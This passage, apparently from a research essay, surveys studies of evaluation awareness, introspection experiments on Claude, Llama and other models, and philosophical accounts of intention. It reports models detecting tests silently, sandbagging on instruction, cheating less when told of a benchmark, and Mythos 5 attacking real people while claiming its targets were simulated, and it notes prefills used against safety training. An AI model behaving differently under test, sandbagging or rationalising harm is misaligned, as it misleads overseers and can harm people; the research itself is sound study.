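Larger models may rely less on formatting to judge whether a prompt is a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to say whether a prompt was a test and explain why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons were about formatting or obviously artificial details. In the largest models, with 12 to 14 billion, this fell to about 60%, and about 35% were that the model recognised a known benchmark or had worked out what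 the prompt was for.

The models gave these explanations when asked, and a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. Singh and Chaudhary therefore also estimated how much each token of a prompt contributed to the verdict in two Phi-3 models. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one, which fits the idea that the larger model took more of the prompt into account. But both models had been asked whether the prompt was a test, so the result doesn't show that either would have considered the possibility without being asked.

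### Measuring awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations without a question about testing, so a description that mentions testing is less likely to have been suggested by the question. In a version of the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer and never mentioned a test, but one description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

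Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such descriptions to measure how often Claude was aware of being tested. They picked 50 random tokens from Claude's side of each transcript, generated a description for each, and had another model check whether any description referred to a test. If at least one did, they counted the whole transcript as aware. By this measure, Anthropic reports, Claude was aware of being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in 16% of tests of whether it would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files. Claude never mentioned a test in the destructive-coding transcripts. In real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on them, the measured rate of awareness was under 1%.

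Nobody can check these figures against what Claude believed, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect the belief and tested whether the measurement changed too.

They first compared tests with real use. Measured awareness of being tested was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten Claude never mentioned testing. Among 50 real coding transcripts from inside Anthropic, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. So the method can flag a conversation about evaluations even when Claude doesn't believe it is being tested, though this can't explain the result for ordinary coding problems.

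Next they steered Claude using the difference between its activations for a prompt saying it was being tested and for a similar prompt that didn't say so. They added or subtracted this direction while Claude worked through six evaluations. Adding it raised measured awareness in all six, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness. This shows that the descriptions depend on something in the activations. It is weaker evidence that they depend on a belief, because adding the idea of testing could make the verbalizer mention testing whether or not Claude applied the idea to itself.

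Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell in every case, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Rewriting a question this way also removes its exam-like layout, so this comparison has the problem that Devbunova identified.

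Some descriptions that counted as awareness were close to remarks about format. One, "Consistent with swebench task format", might mean only that Claude recognised a familiar kind of problem. The description from the blackmail scenario is harder to explain this way because it mentions a possible purpose for constructing the scenario. But that purpose could have come from the verbalizer rather than from Claude.

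Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the percentages are not calibrated, meaning that 26% doesn't imply that Claude believed it was being tested 26% of the time. The choice of 50 tokens is arbitrary and has a large effect. If a share $p$ of descriptions refer to testing, independently of each other, the share of transcripts that count as aware is

$$1 - (1-p)^{50}.$$

Even when $p$ is only 0.6%, checking 50 tokens gives 26%, while checking five would give 3%. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail evaluation, it detected awareness less often than Claude openly stated it, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a reply thousands of tokens long. The figures are therefore useful for comparing evaluations, and the gap between 26% and under 1% is large enough to take seriously.

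### Does the belief change what the model does?

Researchers can build a model that believes it is being tested without saying so. Devbunova describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then found a direction in its activations whose removal suppressed that behaviour. It is harder to tell whether anything similar happens in models that nobody trained to do this.

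Nguyen and colleagues tested whether steering a model affected sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose. Llama 3.3 70B answered 58.6% of a set of questions about hazardous knowledge correctly, and 15.6% when the researchers instructed it to sandbag. Steering with their probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Steering with individual features recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%, so some of the recovery probably came from general disruption. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the model was in real use recovered 83%. Llama could clearly act on information about its situation, but the direction that the probe read contributed little to this behavior.

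Heidari and colleagues got a clearer effect by steering four models towards the "evaluator" side of their direction. This raised the rating for evaluation awareness in the models' replies by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction therefore influences whether a model talks about being tested, but this result doesn't show that it influences how the model acts in response to being tested.

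Nayan and colleagues measured how often models went along with harmful requests, which is closer to measuring a decision. Across 35 models, the average rate was 18.0%. It fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt said that the situation was real. If the models had been behaving well because they thought they were being tested, these two statements should have had opposite effects. Both may instead have signalled that the reply mattered.

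The researchers also steered Llama 3.1 8B at three layers. Steering towards "evaluation" made it go along with harmful requests more often, and steering towards "deployment" made it do so less often, each by about 7.5 percentage points. Random directions had no such effect, so this is good evidence that the direction can affect a choice. However, steering towards "evaluation" had the opposite effect to telling models about a grader. Perhaps the direction has more to do with whether the consequences are real than with whether anyone is watching.

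In one experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 responded much more strongly than the earlier Fable 5.1 to being told about a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving both models a task that tempts them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 seems to have set out to do something different because of what it read, and that kind of change would make a belief evidence of an intention. But peralice tested the sentence on a single task and calls the result very tentative, and Fable 5.2 may have taken the sentence as a warning not to cheat. The prompt also told the model openly about the benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show that an unspoken suspicion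 has the same effect.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its published report on the model's testing, addresses unspoken awareness of being tested more directly. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts from an audit, and a judge scored how far the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored high enough to link the awareness to a particular choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

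Taken literally, this is the link between belief and action that the other studies lack. But the judge inferred the link from the investigator's findings rather than from a measured effect. Cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, the awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. To measure the effect, researchers would have to suppress the state in the same scenarios and count how many choices changed.

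The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release and published its findings in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. A model can consider this possibility without believing it. It is also hard to learn how the thought affects the model's behavior, because there are hardly any runs without it for comparison.

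Even when a model says it is being tested and acts accordingly, its action may not depend on that belief. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, the earlier Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

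In those situations, Mythos 5 doesn't seem to have needed to believe the targets were simulated to carry out the attack. When it did call them simulated, it may have been justifying something it was going to do anyway. It may also have recognized them as real people only when someone asked, because a direct question can lead a model to work out something it hadn't considered while acting. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give this effect of questioning as a reason to read activations instead. Mythos 5's activations during the attack might show whether it already represented its targets as real people.

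## Can a model tell what it meant to say?

If a user asks a model what it meant by a reply, the model may describe an intention that it made up when it read the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its own arithmetic clearly didn't match its computation. To add 36 and 59, it combined an estimate of about 92 with a last digit of 5 to get 95, but it said it had carried the 1. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but learned to add through a different process.

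Claude's explanation is like the reasons people gave for recommending Tide. It is wrong about how Claude reached its answer, but not about what Claude meant to say. If a user asked Claude whether it had meant to say 95, "yes" might well be correct, but it would be useless as evidence that Claude can report its intentions, because anyone reading the conversation could say the same. To test whether a model can report an intention, researchers need a case in which the words in its reply differ from what it was going to say.

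### What counts as introspection

Jack Lindsey, the first author of the arithmetic study, later tried to create such a case in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The paper sets four conditions for introspection. Two of them are that a model's description of its state must be accurate and that it must depend on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. If a model calls itself a language model only because it was trained to, its description is accurate but doesn't depend on its state.

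Lindsey's third condition is that this dependence must be internal. A model steered towards one topic may say after a few sentences that it keeps returning to that topic, but it could have learned this by reading its own output. The fourth condition is that the model must register a fact about its state before reporting that fact. Suppose researchers steer a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin its answer with "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because the steering made that word more likely. Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown directly that any model meets the fourth condition.

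Lindsey cites a looser definition by Comsa and Shanahan, which requires only that a self-report be accurate and partly caused by the state it describes. A model could satisfy this by reading its own transcript. Lindsey prefers a stricter one by Song and colleagues, under which introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation. The access criterion needs a similar restriction. A colleague who overheard the receptionist's call could also say what she had meant, but only the receptionist could have said so before she spoke.

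### Disowning "bread"

Developers can write part of a model's reply for it, and the model then processes this prefill as if it had produced the words. Lindsey used prefills to run roughly the same experiment on Claude that Lind and colleagues had run on speakers with headsets. He gave Claude an ordinary sentence and asked what word it brought to mind. He then prefilled Claude's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude Opus 4.1 normally said that it was an accident.

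Lindsey then repeated the conversation with one change to Claude's activations. To find a direction for "bread", he took the activation just before Claude's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average from the same point in 100 similar prompts about other words:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other words}}.$$

Lindsey added this direction to Claude's activations while it read the original sentence, before the prefilled word. He calls this concept injection, a form of steering used to see what a model reports about its state. This time Claude said it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind. It then seemed to find the reason too strange and backed away from the claim. In another example, its invented reason was more plausible and Claude stood by it.

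The text before Claude's answer was the same in both versions, so the difference between the answers must have come from the activations.

Lindsey tested 50 random pairs of a sentence and a prefilled word, using several layers and five injection strengths. He compared injecting nothing, injecting the concept that matched the prefilled word, and injecting a random different concept. Another Claude model judged whether each reply disowned the word. Replies like the one about bread, which claimed the word and then retreated, did not count as disowning it. In one range of layers, injecting the matching concept made Opus 4.1 disown the word significantly less often. Lindsey also checked whether Claude could still copy out the original sentence, to make sure the injection hadn't overwritten it.

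In a further control, he injected the concept after the prefill, while Claude was processing the question about whether it had meant the word. This had no similar effect. So Claude accepts "bread" as intended only if the concept is present before the word appears, not merely by the time it answers.

The effect was strongest when the concept was injected slightly more than halfway through Claude's layers. Injecting it about two-thirds of the way through, where Claude was best at naming injected concepts, didn't work. Lindsey infers that Claude uses different mechanisms for reporting what it is thinking about and for checking whether a reply fits its earlier state. If that is right, success at one task is little evidence of success at the other.

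Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest effects among the nine released Claude models that Lindsey tested, and many of the others showed smaller ones. The smaller effects could easily be noise. Lindsey gave each model the score from whichever layer and strength worked best, and with 50 trials the standard error of a rate near one half is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.07.$$

The best of many such measurements will usually look like an improvement of several percentage points even if the injection does nothing. This is less of a worry for Opus 4.1 because the effect appeared across neighbouring layers.

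### An earlier state or a second guess?

To decide whether it meant "bread", Claude has to judge how likely it was to say that word. Lindsey describes two ways it could do this. It could look back at what it had predicted before the reply, which would be something like remembering an intention. Or it could ignore that prediction and work out again, from the sentence, what it would have said. The same two explanations are possible for the speakers who corrected the wrong colour word.

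Lindsey thinks that Opus 4 and 4.1 look back, at least in part. He suggests that an attention head could search earlier positions for a prediction that matches the word in the reply. Such a mechanism would be useful because people often use prefills to get around a model's safety training, and a model that recognises a prefill can change what it says next. Lindsey's direction for "bread" also supports this reading, because he took it from a point where Claude was about to talk about bread.

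But Lindsey added that direction to the sentence Claude was reading, not to the last token before the reply, where Claude would have predicted its answer. The injection may have made an unrelated sentence seem related to bread. If Claude then worked out again what it would have said, "bread" would look like a reasonable answer. Claude could still copy the sentence, which shows that it still had the words, but not that it still understood them in the same way.

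The same problem arose when researchers steered a model at the last word of a line of verse, since they may have changed its record of that word instead of its plan for a rhyme. Researchers could separate the two explanations by leaving the sentence alone and changing only the activation just before the reply. If Claude then accepted "bread", a distorted reading of the sentence couldn't explain it. For now, the "bread" experiment is good evidence that Claude's answer depends on its earlier activations, and weaker evidence that those activations contained an intention.

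### Other experiments with prefilled replies

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inject concepts into Claude, so they can only repeat the experiment on other models. Most replications published in 2026 are of a different experiment by Lindsey, in which a model has to detect an injected thought, but a few studies test whether models recognise prefills.

The experiment closest to the original is in *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026), which used Llama 3.1 70B. It paired open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with specific ones, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". Given the same open prompt repeatedly, the chat-trained model tended to choose the same topic, much more than the version without chat training did. This suggests that the chat-trained model had largely settled on a topic before its first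 word.

The researchers then prefilled the answer to the open prompt with words like "Haggis is". They told Llama that there was a 50% chance of a prefill, and asked it to finish its answer and then judge whether the beginning was its own. Just before it made this judgement, they replaced the keys and values stored for the open prompt with those for the haggis prompt, leaving the answer itself unchanged. In the five topics where Llama reliably detected the prefill, the swap reduced its probability of reporting one from between 56% and 99% to below 1% in four topics and 16% in the other. The opposite swap could make Llama report a prefill when there was none. This worked in all eight topics they tried, although in some they had to make the swap at the right moment.

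Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret this as Llama comparing its answer with a stored intention. But the swap also replaced the stored question. Once that question is about haggis, "Haggis is" is the natural way to begin an answer, and a model could infer this without remembering any intention. The experiment therefore has the same ambiguity as the one with "bread".

It does count against one simpler explanation, that a model keeps track of how surprising each token was and disowns a reply whose opening was unexpected. A token's surprise is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it, so an expected word scores near zero. Asvin G. and Lindsey had already found directions that represent this quantity in Llama. When they applied only the part of the swap along those and related directions, the verdict didn't change. The rest of the swap had the full effect by itself.

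Llama may also misreport why it reached a verdict. In one transcript, it correctly detected a prefill about a colour and explained that the first sentence was more poetic than its usual style. The instructions had told it to look for unfamiliar phrasing, so this was an obvious reason to give. But in the swap experiments, the verdict changed even though the phrasing of the answer stayed the same.

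Style matters in some models. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as indie and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model always gave the same answer. They then inserted text that argued for the other option. When asked whether it had written everything in its earlier replies, Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the insertion method. It never denied writing its own text. With a more helpful prompt, it detected 95% of one type of insertion.

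Claude also often returned to its usual preference without reporting an insertion. Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar style best predicted whether a model disowned text, while a contradiction of its preference best predicted whether it changed course. If Claude had been checking the text against a remembered intention, the contradiction should have been the best clue that the text wasn't its own.

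Models use even more superficial clues in long coding transcripts. Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags as a sign that someone else had written a message, and removing the tags substantially changed how often it disowned messages. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything in these transcripts, including most of its own successful work.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, asked ten open models Lindsey's question about prefilled replies to harmful requests. On average, the models said they had meant 25.3% of the replies. When they disowned a reply, they mostly cited safety, which sounds more like an inference about what they should have said than a memory of what they had been about to say.

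These studies replicate the finding that models sometimes disown words they didn't choose. The Llama experiment partly replicates the finding that changing earlier activations can make a model accept such words. None of the three injects a single concept before an unrelated word, as Lindsey did.

### Injected thoughts and aquariums

In the more widely replicated experiment, Lindsey told Claude that he could inject thoughts into its activations and would do so in half the trials. He then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To succeed, Claude had to say that it had noticed something before it named the concept. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one.

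In one failed trial, which injected the concept "ocean", Claude said that it detected nothing and that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Injection didn't make Claude answer "yes" to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the successes. But Claude also added details that Lindsey has no way to check, such as that a thought felt unnaturally intense.

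Lindsey also tested whether models can control what they represent. He asked them to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, and measured how closely their activations matched the direction for that word. The match was usually above normal even when he told them not to think about aquariums, but it was stronger when he told them to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to telling them to. In Opus 4.1, the match had disappeared by the last layer, so the thought had essentially no effect on the sentence.

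Like the J-space experiment in which Claude thought about citrus fruit while copying a sentence, this result is evidence that a model can represent something separate from the words it is writing. It isn't evidence of access, because nobody asked the models to report the state. Lindsey suggests that an instruction to think about a word simply marks it as worth attending to, as an instruction to talk about it would.

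### What other models can detect

Other researchers have found that open models can also detect injected thoughts. How often they do depends greatly on their training and on the wording of the question.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, tested whether Gemma 3 27B could detect injected thoughts, using 500 concepts. The version without chat training reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, could tell the difference only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, not after training on good replies alone.

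The paper also finds that some features in Gemma promote "no" as the default answer to the question about injected thoughts. Other features, in earlier layers, respond to various unusual changes in the activations and suppress the first group. Training to refuse requests seems to strengthen the default. When the researchers removed Gemma's refusal direction, the share of injections it detected rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while the rate of false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model that denies having a particular thought may therefore have information about that thought but be less likely to report it because of its training.

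*Latent Introspection* found something similar in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. As before, the researchers turned the injection off before asking about it, so the model could detect it only through its stored keys and values. When the prompt included no explanation of how this could work, the probability that the model reported an injection was 0.3% if there had been one and 0.2% if there hadn't. The researchers then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier activations. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. A model reporting an intention after a reply would also have to rely on stored activations.

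The effect of the document is hard to interpret, though. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. The Qwen model did best, at 84%, when the prompt contained a long passage of meaningless filler text followed by a vague question about what seemed "salient". It did about as well when the prompt said that the researchers had changed its weights, although they had changed its activations. It apparently detected an effect of the intervention without identifying the intervention itself.

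Training can greatly improve performance on this task. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to report concepts injected at a single token. At the best injection strength, the model named 17 of 20 concepts it hadn't been trained on, and it gave no false reports in 60 trials. Fonseca Rivera didn't test whether the training helped the model recognise prefilled words.

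### Noticing a change without knowing what changed

A model may detect an injected thought without identifying its content. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, but neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of trials at any layer. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8% of the time. If it had partial access to the content, its wrong answers should have been related to the right one.

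Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models notice that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people invent plausible reasons for what they do. In their controls, steered models also made quite strange claims. At one layer and steering strength, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as if it had hands. It detected injected thoughts more often than that, so the effect remains, but the wording of the question probably caused some of its reports.

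*Latent Introspection* seems to disagree, because its model could often pick the right concept from a list of nine. It almost always identified "programming", though it never identified "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that this method doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from being more likely to mention it. An injected concept leaves traces in the stored keys and values, which could make the model more likely to pick the matching item even if it doesn't recognise that it was thinking about that concept.

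Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether even a model that detects an intervention is detecting something about its own state. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded some size would often be right without representing anything about itself. To test whether models detect interventions or just anything unusual, they added trials that left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported injected thoughts in these trials. Even when given a separate option for a manipulated prompt, the models couldn't reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injected thoughts.

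Singh and colleagues conclude only that passing Lindsey's test isn't enough to show that these models can introspect, not that they can't. Whether a model can tell an injected thought from one caused by the prompt may matter less for the narrower question of intention. The receptionist's intention came from the diary, and she could report it without knowing how it had formed. But she did need to know its content, and that she was going to say it rather than just having it on her mind.

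A signal that something is unusual doesn't identify a particular word or show that the model intended to say it. The "bread" experiment gives better evidence about content, because the injected concept had to match the prefilled word. A general sense that something was odd would not have made Claude more likely to accept that particular word. But the match doesn't show that Claude distinguished a word it was going to say from one that was merely represented internally.

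### From a word to a sentence

In Lindsey's experiment, Opus 4.1 partly meets the access criterion for single words. Whether it claimed to have meant a word depended on its activations before the word appeared, and no one could have predicted the change in its answer from the text. We don't yet know whether those activations were an intention or an altered impression of the sentence. The model invented its reasons for having meant the word, but that doesn't make the claim worthless, since people also invent reasons for choices they really made.

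A sentence is harder for a model to recognise, and Lindsey leaves the question of whether models can recognise injected propositions to future research. Tests without injection can be just as narrow. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a task in which a model predicts the first, second or third word of the answer it is about to give. A model could predict all three correctly and still be unable to say what the answer would claim.

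Asvin G. and Lindsey's experiment comes closer, because it tested the topic of a whole reply. Llama could tell that an answer about haggis wasn't the one it would have given. But someone who meant to praise haggis would also disown a reply that called it disgusting, and a test based on topics can't distinguish praise of haggis from criticism of it. Wang and colleagues inserted text that argued for the opposite of what a model preferred, and without extra help Opus 4.5 disowned it in at most about a third of cases.

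Researchers could test whether a model has access to the whole message it meant to convey by prefilling a reply with the right topic, style and vocabulary but the wrong claim. A receptionist who meant to say that the dentist had moved the appointment would disown a sentence saying that the patient had. A model would have to disown the prefilled reply in the same way, and it would have to accept the reply if researchers changed its earlier state to represent the other claim.

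## Do these internal states count as intentions?

The "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku were active before the line began and influenced how it ended. That might be enough to count as a small intention to end the line with a particular word. It depends on what an intention is, and philosophers developed most theories of intention with people in mind. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces disputes about language models to deeper disagreements about language and cognition.

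### A network with no separate beliefs

Some philosophers have argued that a neural network might have no beliefs or intentions. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) discuss folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people's behaviour by what they believe, want and intend. They argue that it relies on an assumption they call propositional modularity, which is that beliefs and desires are separate states, each with a meaning and each able to have its own effects. Because the states are separate, a man can forget where he hid the car keys without forgetting anything else. One state can also affect behaviour when another does not. A woman might have two good reasons to go to her office, to see her assistant and to read her email, but go because of only one of them.

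Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, to classify sixteen statements, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. It also classified new statements sensibly, rating "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false. But no part of the network stored the information that dogs have fur. Each verdict depended on connections that the other verdicts also used, and the hidden units had no obvious meanings. A second network, trained with one extra statement about fish, had different connection strengths throughout, so the added belief did not correspond to a separate part of the network.

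The argument runs as follows:

1. Folk psychology requires beliefs, desires and similar states to be separate, meaningful and individually effective.
2. A network that stores all its information across the same connections contains nothing with all of these properties.
3. So if human memory works like such a network, folk psychology is badly wrong and people have no beliefs.

The conclusion about people is conditional, but a language model is certainly a neural network. If the two premises are right and a model stores its information in this way, it has no beliefs or intentions in the everyday sense.

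Some critics reject the first premise. People explained each other's actions by their beliefs long before they knew anything about brains, so perhaps they never assumed anything about how brains store information. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* also points out that a science can fail to support an everyday idea without refuting it. Quantum physics doesn't vindicate the everyday picture of tables and chairs, but it doesn't follow that there are none. This is a good answer to someone who merely observes that networks contain nothing resembling a belief, but Ramsey and colleagues make the stronger claim that these networks are incompatible with what folk psychology requires. It is hard to establish what folk psychology does require, though. In *What is folk psychology?*, Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) argue that the term is ambiguous, and that in some senses folk psychology isn't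 the kind of thing that could be false.

Others reject the second premise, because separate states can share parts. Many radio stations broadcast through the same air, for example, and a receiver can still pick out one. Ramsey and colleagues considered the suggestion that a belief is a temporary pattern of activity in a network rather than a set of connections. They objected that people keep beliefs for years, even while asleep, but patterns of activity come and go.

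That objection doesn't apply to the intention behind a single sentence, which needs to last only until the sentence ends. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes dispositional attitudes, which a person has even when they are inactive, from occurrent ones, which are active at a given moment. Chalmers expects to find a neural network's dispositional attitudes in its weights and its occurrent ones in its activations. Stich later said the 1990 argument targeted models of belief or "propositional memory", so it is mainly about dispositional attitudes.

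### What features and steering change

As in the 1990 network, individual neurons in language models often have several unrelated functions. But researchers can find directions in the activations, each involving many neurons, that are easier to interpret. The refusal direction and the "rabbit" features each have a recognisable meaning and an effect that researchers can test separately, which is much of what propositional modularity requires.

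Researchers have also tried to change what a model has stored. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues (2022) found a middle layer of GPT-J that was important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Adjusting that layer can make the model put the tower in Rome. The edit affects more than that one answer, since an edited model also advises people who want to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome. However, the model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who really believed that the tower had moved would get both right. The edit is more local than anything Ramsey and colleagues could have done to their network, but what it changes is too fragile to be a clear case of a single belief.

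Steering also shows only what a state can do, not what it did on a particular occasion. Either of the woman's reasons could have taken her to the office, and folk psychology allows that only one of them did. To find out what produced a particular line of verse, researchers need to remove a feature that was already active, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they suppressed "rabbit" and got a line ending in "habit". The "rabbit" features therefore do fairly well on the criteria of being separate and individually effective.

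The case for counting these internal states as intentions is weakest on their meaning. The 1990 argument requires an intention to have content that can be true or false, such as "This line will end in 'rabbit'", and the word "rabbit" alone doesn't qualify. The rhyme experiments haven't found a state with the required kind of content, although the 1990 argument no longer gives much reason to think that a network couldn't contain an intention.

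### Intentions as good explanations

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing these states to it explains its behaviour well enough, even if the states don't correspond to separate internal parts. Daniel Dennett's doubts about Levelt's preverbal message fit this approach. He says we can predict what a chess computer will do from its physics (the physical stance), from what its programmers designed it to do (the design stance), or by assuming that it wants to win and working out what it should do given what it knows (the intentional stance). *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that neither the physical nor the design stance is the best framework for interacting with language models.

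Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply interpretationism to the puzzle of how models could use a new name to refer to a new thing if they only pass on what people have written, as a photocopier does. Suppose a chatbot reads a witness statement, calls an unnamed suspect "Mr Brown", and uses that name consistently from then on. A simple explanation is that it intends to refer to that suspect. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism allows even very simple creatures to have attitudes, and they do not claim that models are conscious. An interpretationist who attributes an intention to a model is therefore claiming less than most people would assume.

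For an interpretationist, the question is whether "Claude meant to end the line with 'rabbit'" is a good explanation of what Claude writes, and the "rabbit" features don't matter in themselves. The explanation fits the finished couplet, but an improviser could have written the same line. Better evidence would come from what Claude does in other circumstances. If researchers inserted a few unhelpful words into the middle of the line and Claude still ended it with "rabbit", that would support the explanation, because improvisation doesn't predict it.

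Perhaps no single stance is enough. *Tools, Agents, and Sycophantic Things* proposes switching between the intentional and design stances, or mixing them. For instance, a model's training on verse explains why its lines tend to rhyme, while an intention might explain why a particular line sets up a comparison that can end with "rabbit".

### A stable tendency to act

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, and they cite Claude's rhyme planning as part of their evidence. They are less sure that models have robust dispositions to act, which they think beliefs and desires also require. A system could represent the world accurately and still behave too erratically for anyone to say what it wants.

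Some of their evidence for such dispositions comes from games. In a study by Mei and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 played a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other decides whether to accept. After a turn as the proposer, GPT-4 tended to ask for less as the responder. Coding agents, models that can edit files and run programs, provide more impressive evidence. They break a job into smaller steps, often write out a plan and follow it, and try something else when a step fails.

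Goldstein and Levinstein nonetheless consider the question open. The user supplies a coding agent's goal, and current agents start each session without memories of earlier ones. Training and prompts also push an agent towards different apparent goals, with no clear order of priority among them. They think instability may be the most serious problem, because slightly rewording a prompt can change what a model does. One response is to treat each conversation as involving a different agent with its own aims. Another is that the varied behaviour serves a stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

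Instability is much less of a problem for sentence-level intentions than for lasting desires. A person whose opinions change daily can still intend each sentence they say. The "rabbit" features would have to guide Claude only to the end of one line, and they needn't reappear the next time someone asks for a poem about a carrot. But an intention usually depends on other attitudes, such as wanting to complete the couplet and believing that "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it". If Claude had no stable aims even within a single conversation, it would be harder to say that it chose "rabbit" for a purpose.

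Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that an attitude is an internal state with the right content and the right role in the system. Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists will find it easier than interpretationists to decide whether models have attitudes, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals but much less behavioural evidence than they have for people.

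On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Williams points out that the "rabbit" features help to produce the word "rabbit", but training may not have selected them for that. On one theory, a thing's function depends on what it was selected for, so the heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts survived by doing it. In the first stage of training, a model only predicts what other people have already written. Representing "rabbit" early would help it predict a human poet's next words, so the features would function like the detective's list. In later training, a model may be rewarded for replies it writes itself. If the same features persisted because they led to good replies, they would function like the shopper's list. Two models with identical activations could then differ in whether they had an intention, depending on how they came to have those activations.

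*Chatting with Bots* (2024), by Williams and Tim Bayne, discusses states that resemble instructions more than a single word does. Todd and colleagues found function vectors, which are compact representations of a task, such as translating from English to Spanish or finding a word's opposite. Adding one to a model's activations can make the model perform the task on many different inputs, and removing it can interrupt the task. A function vector for "give the opposite" isn't just a leaning towards a particular word, because it applies equally to "hot" and "rich", but this also makes it less specific than a message. A sentence-level intention would need to be both specific and directive, whereas the "rabbit" features are specific but don't represent an instruction.

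### From concepts to attitudes

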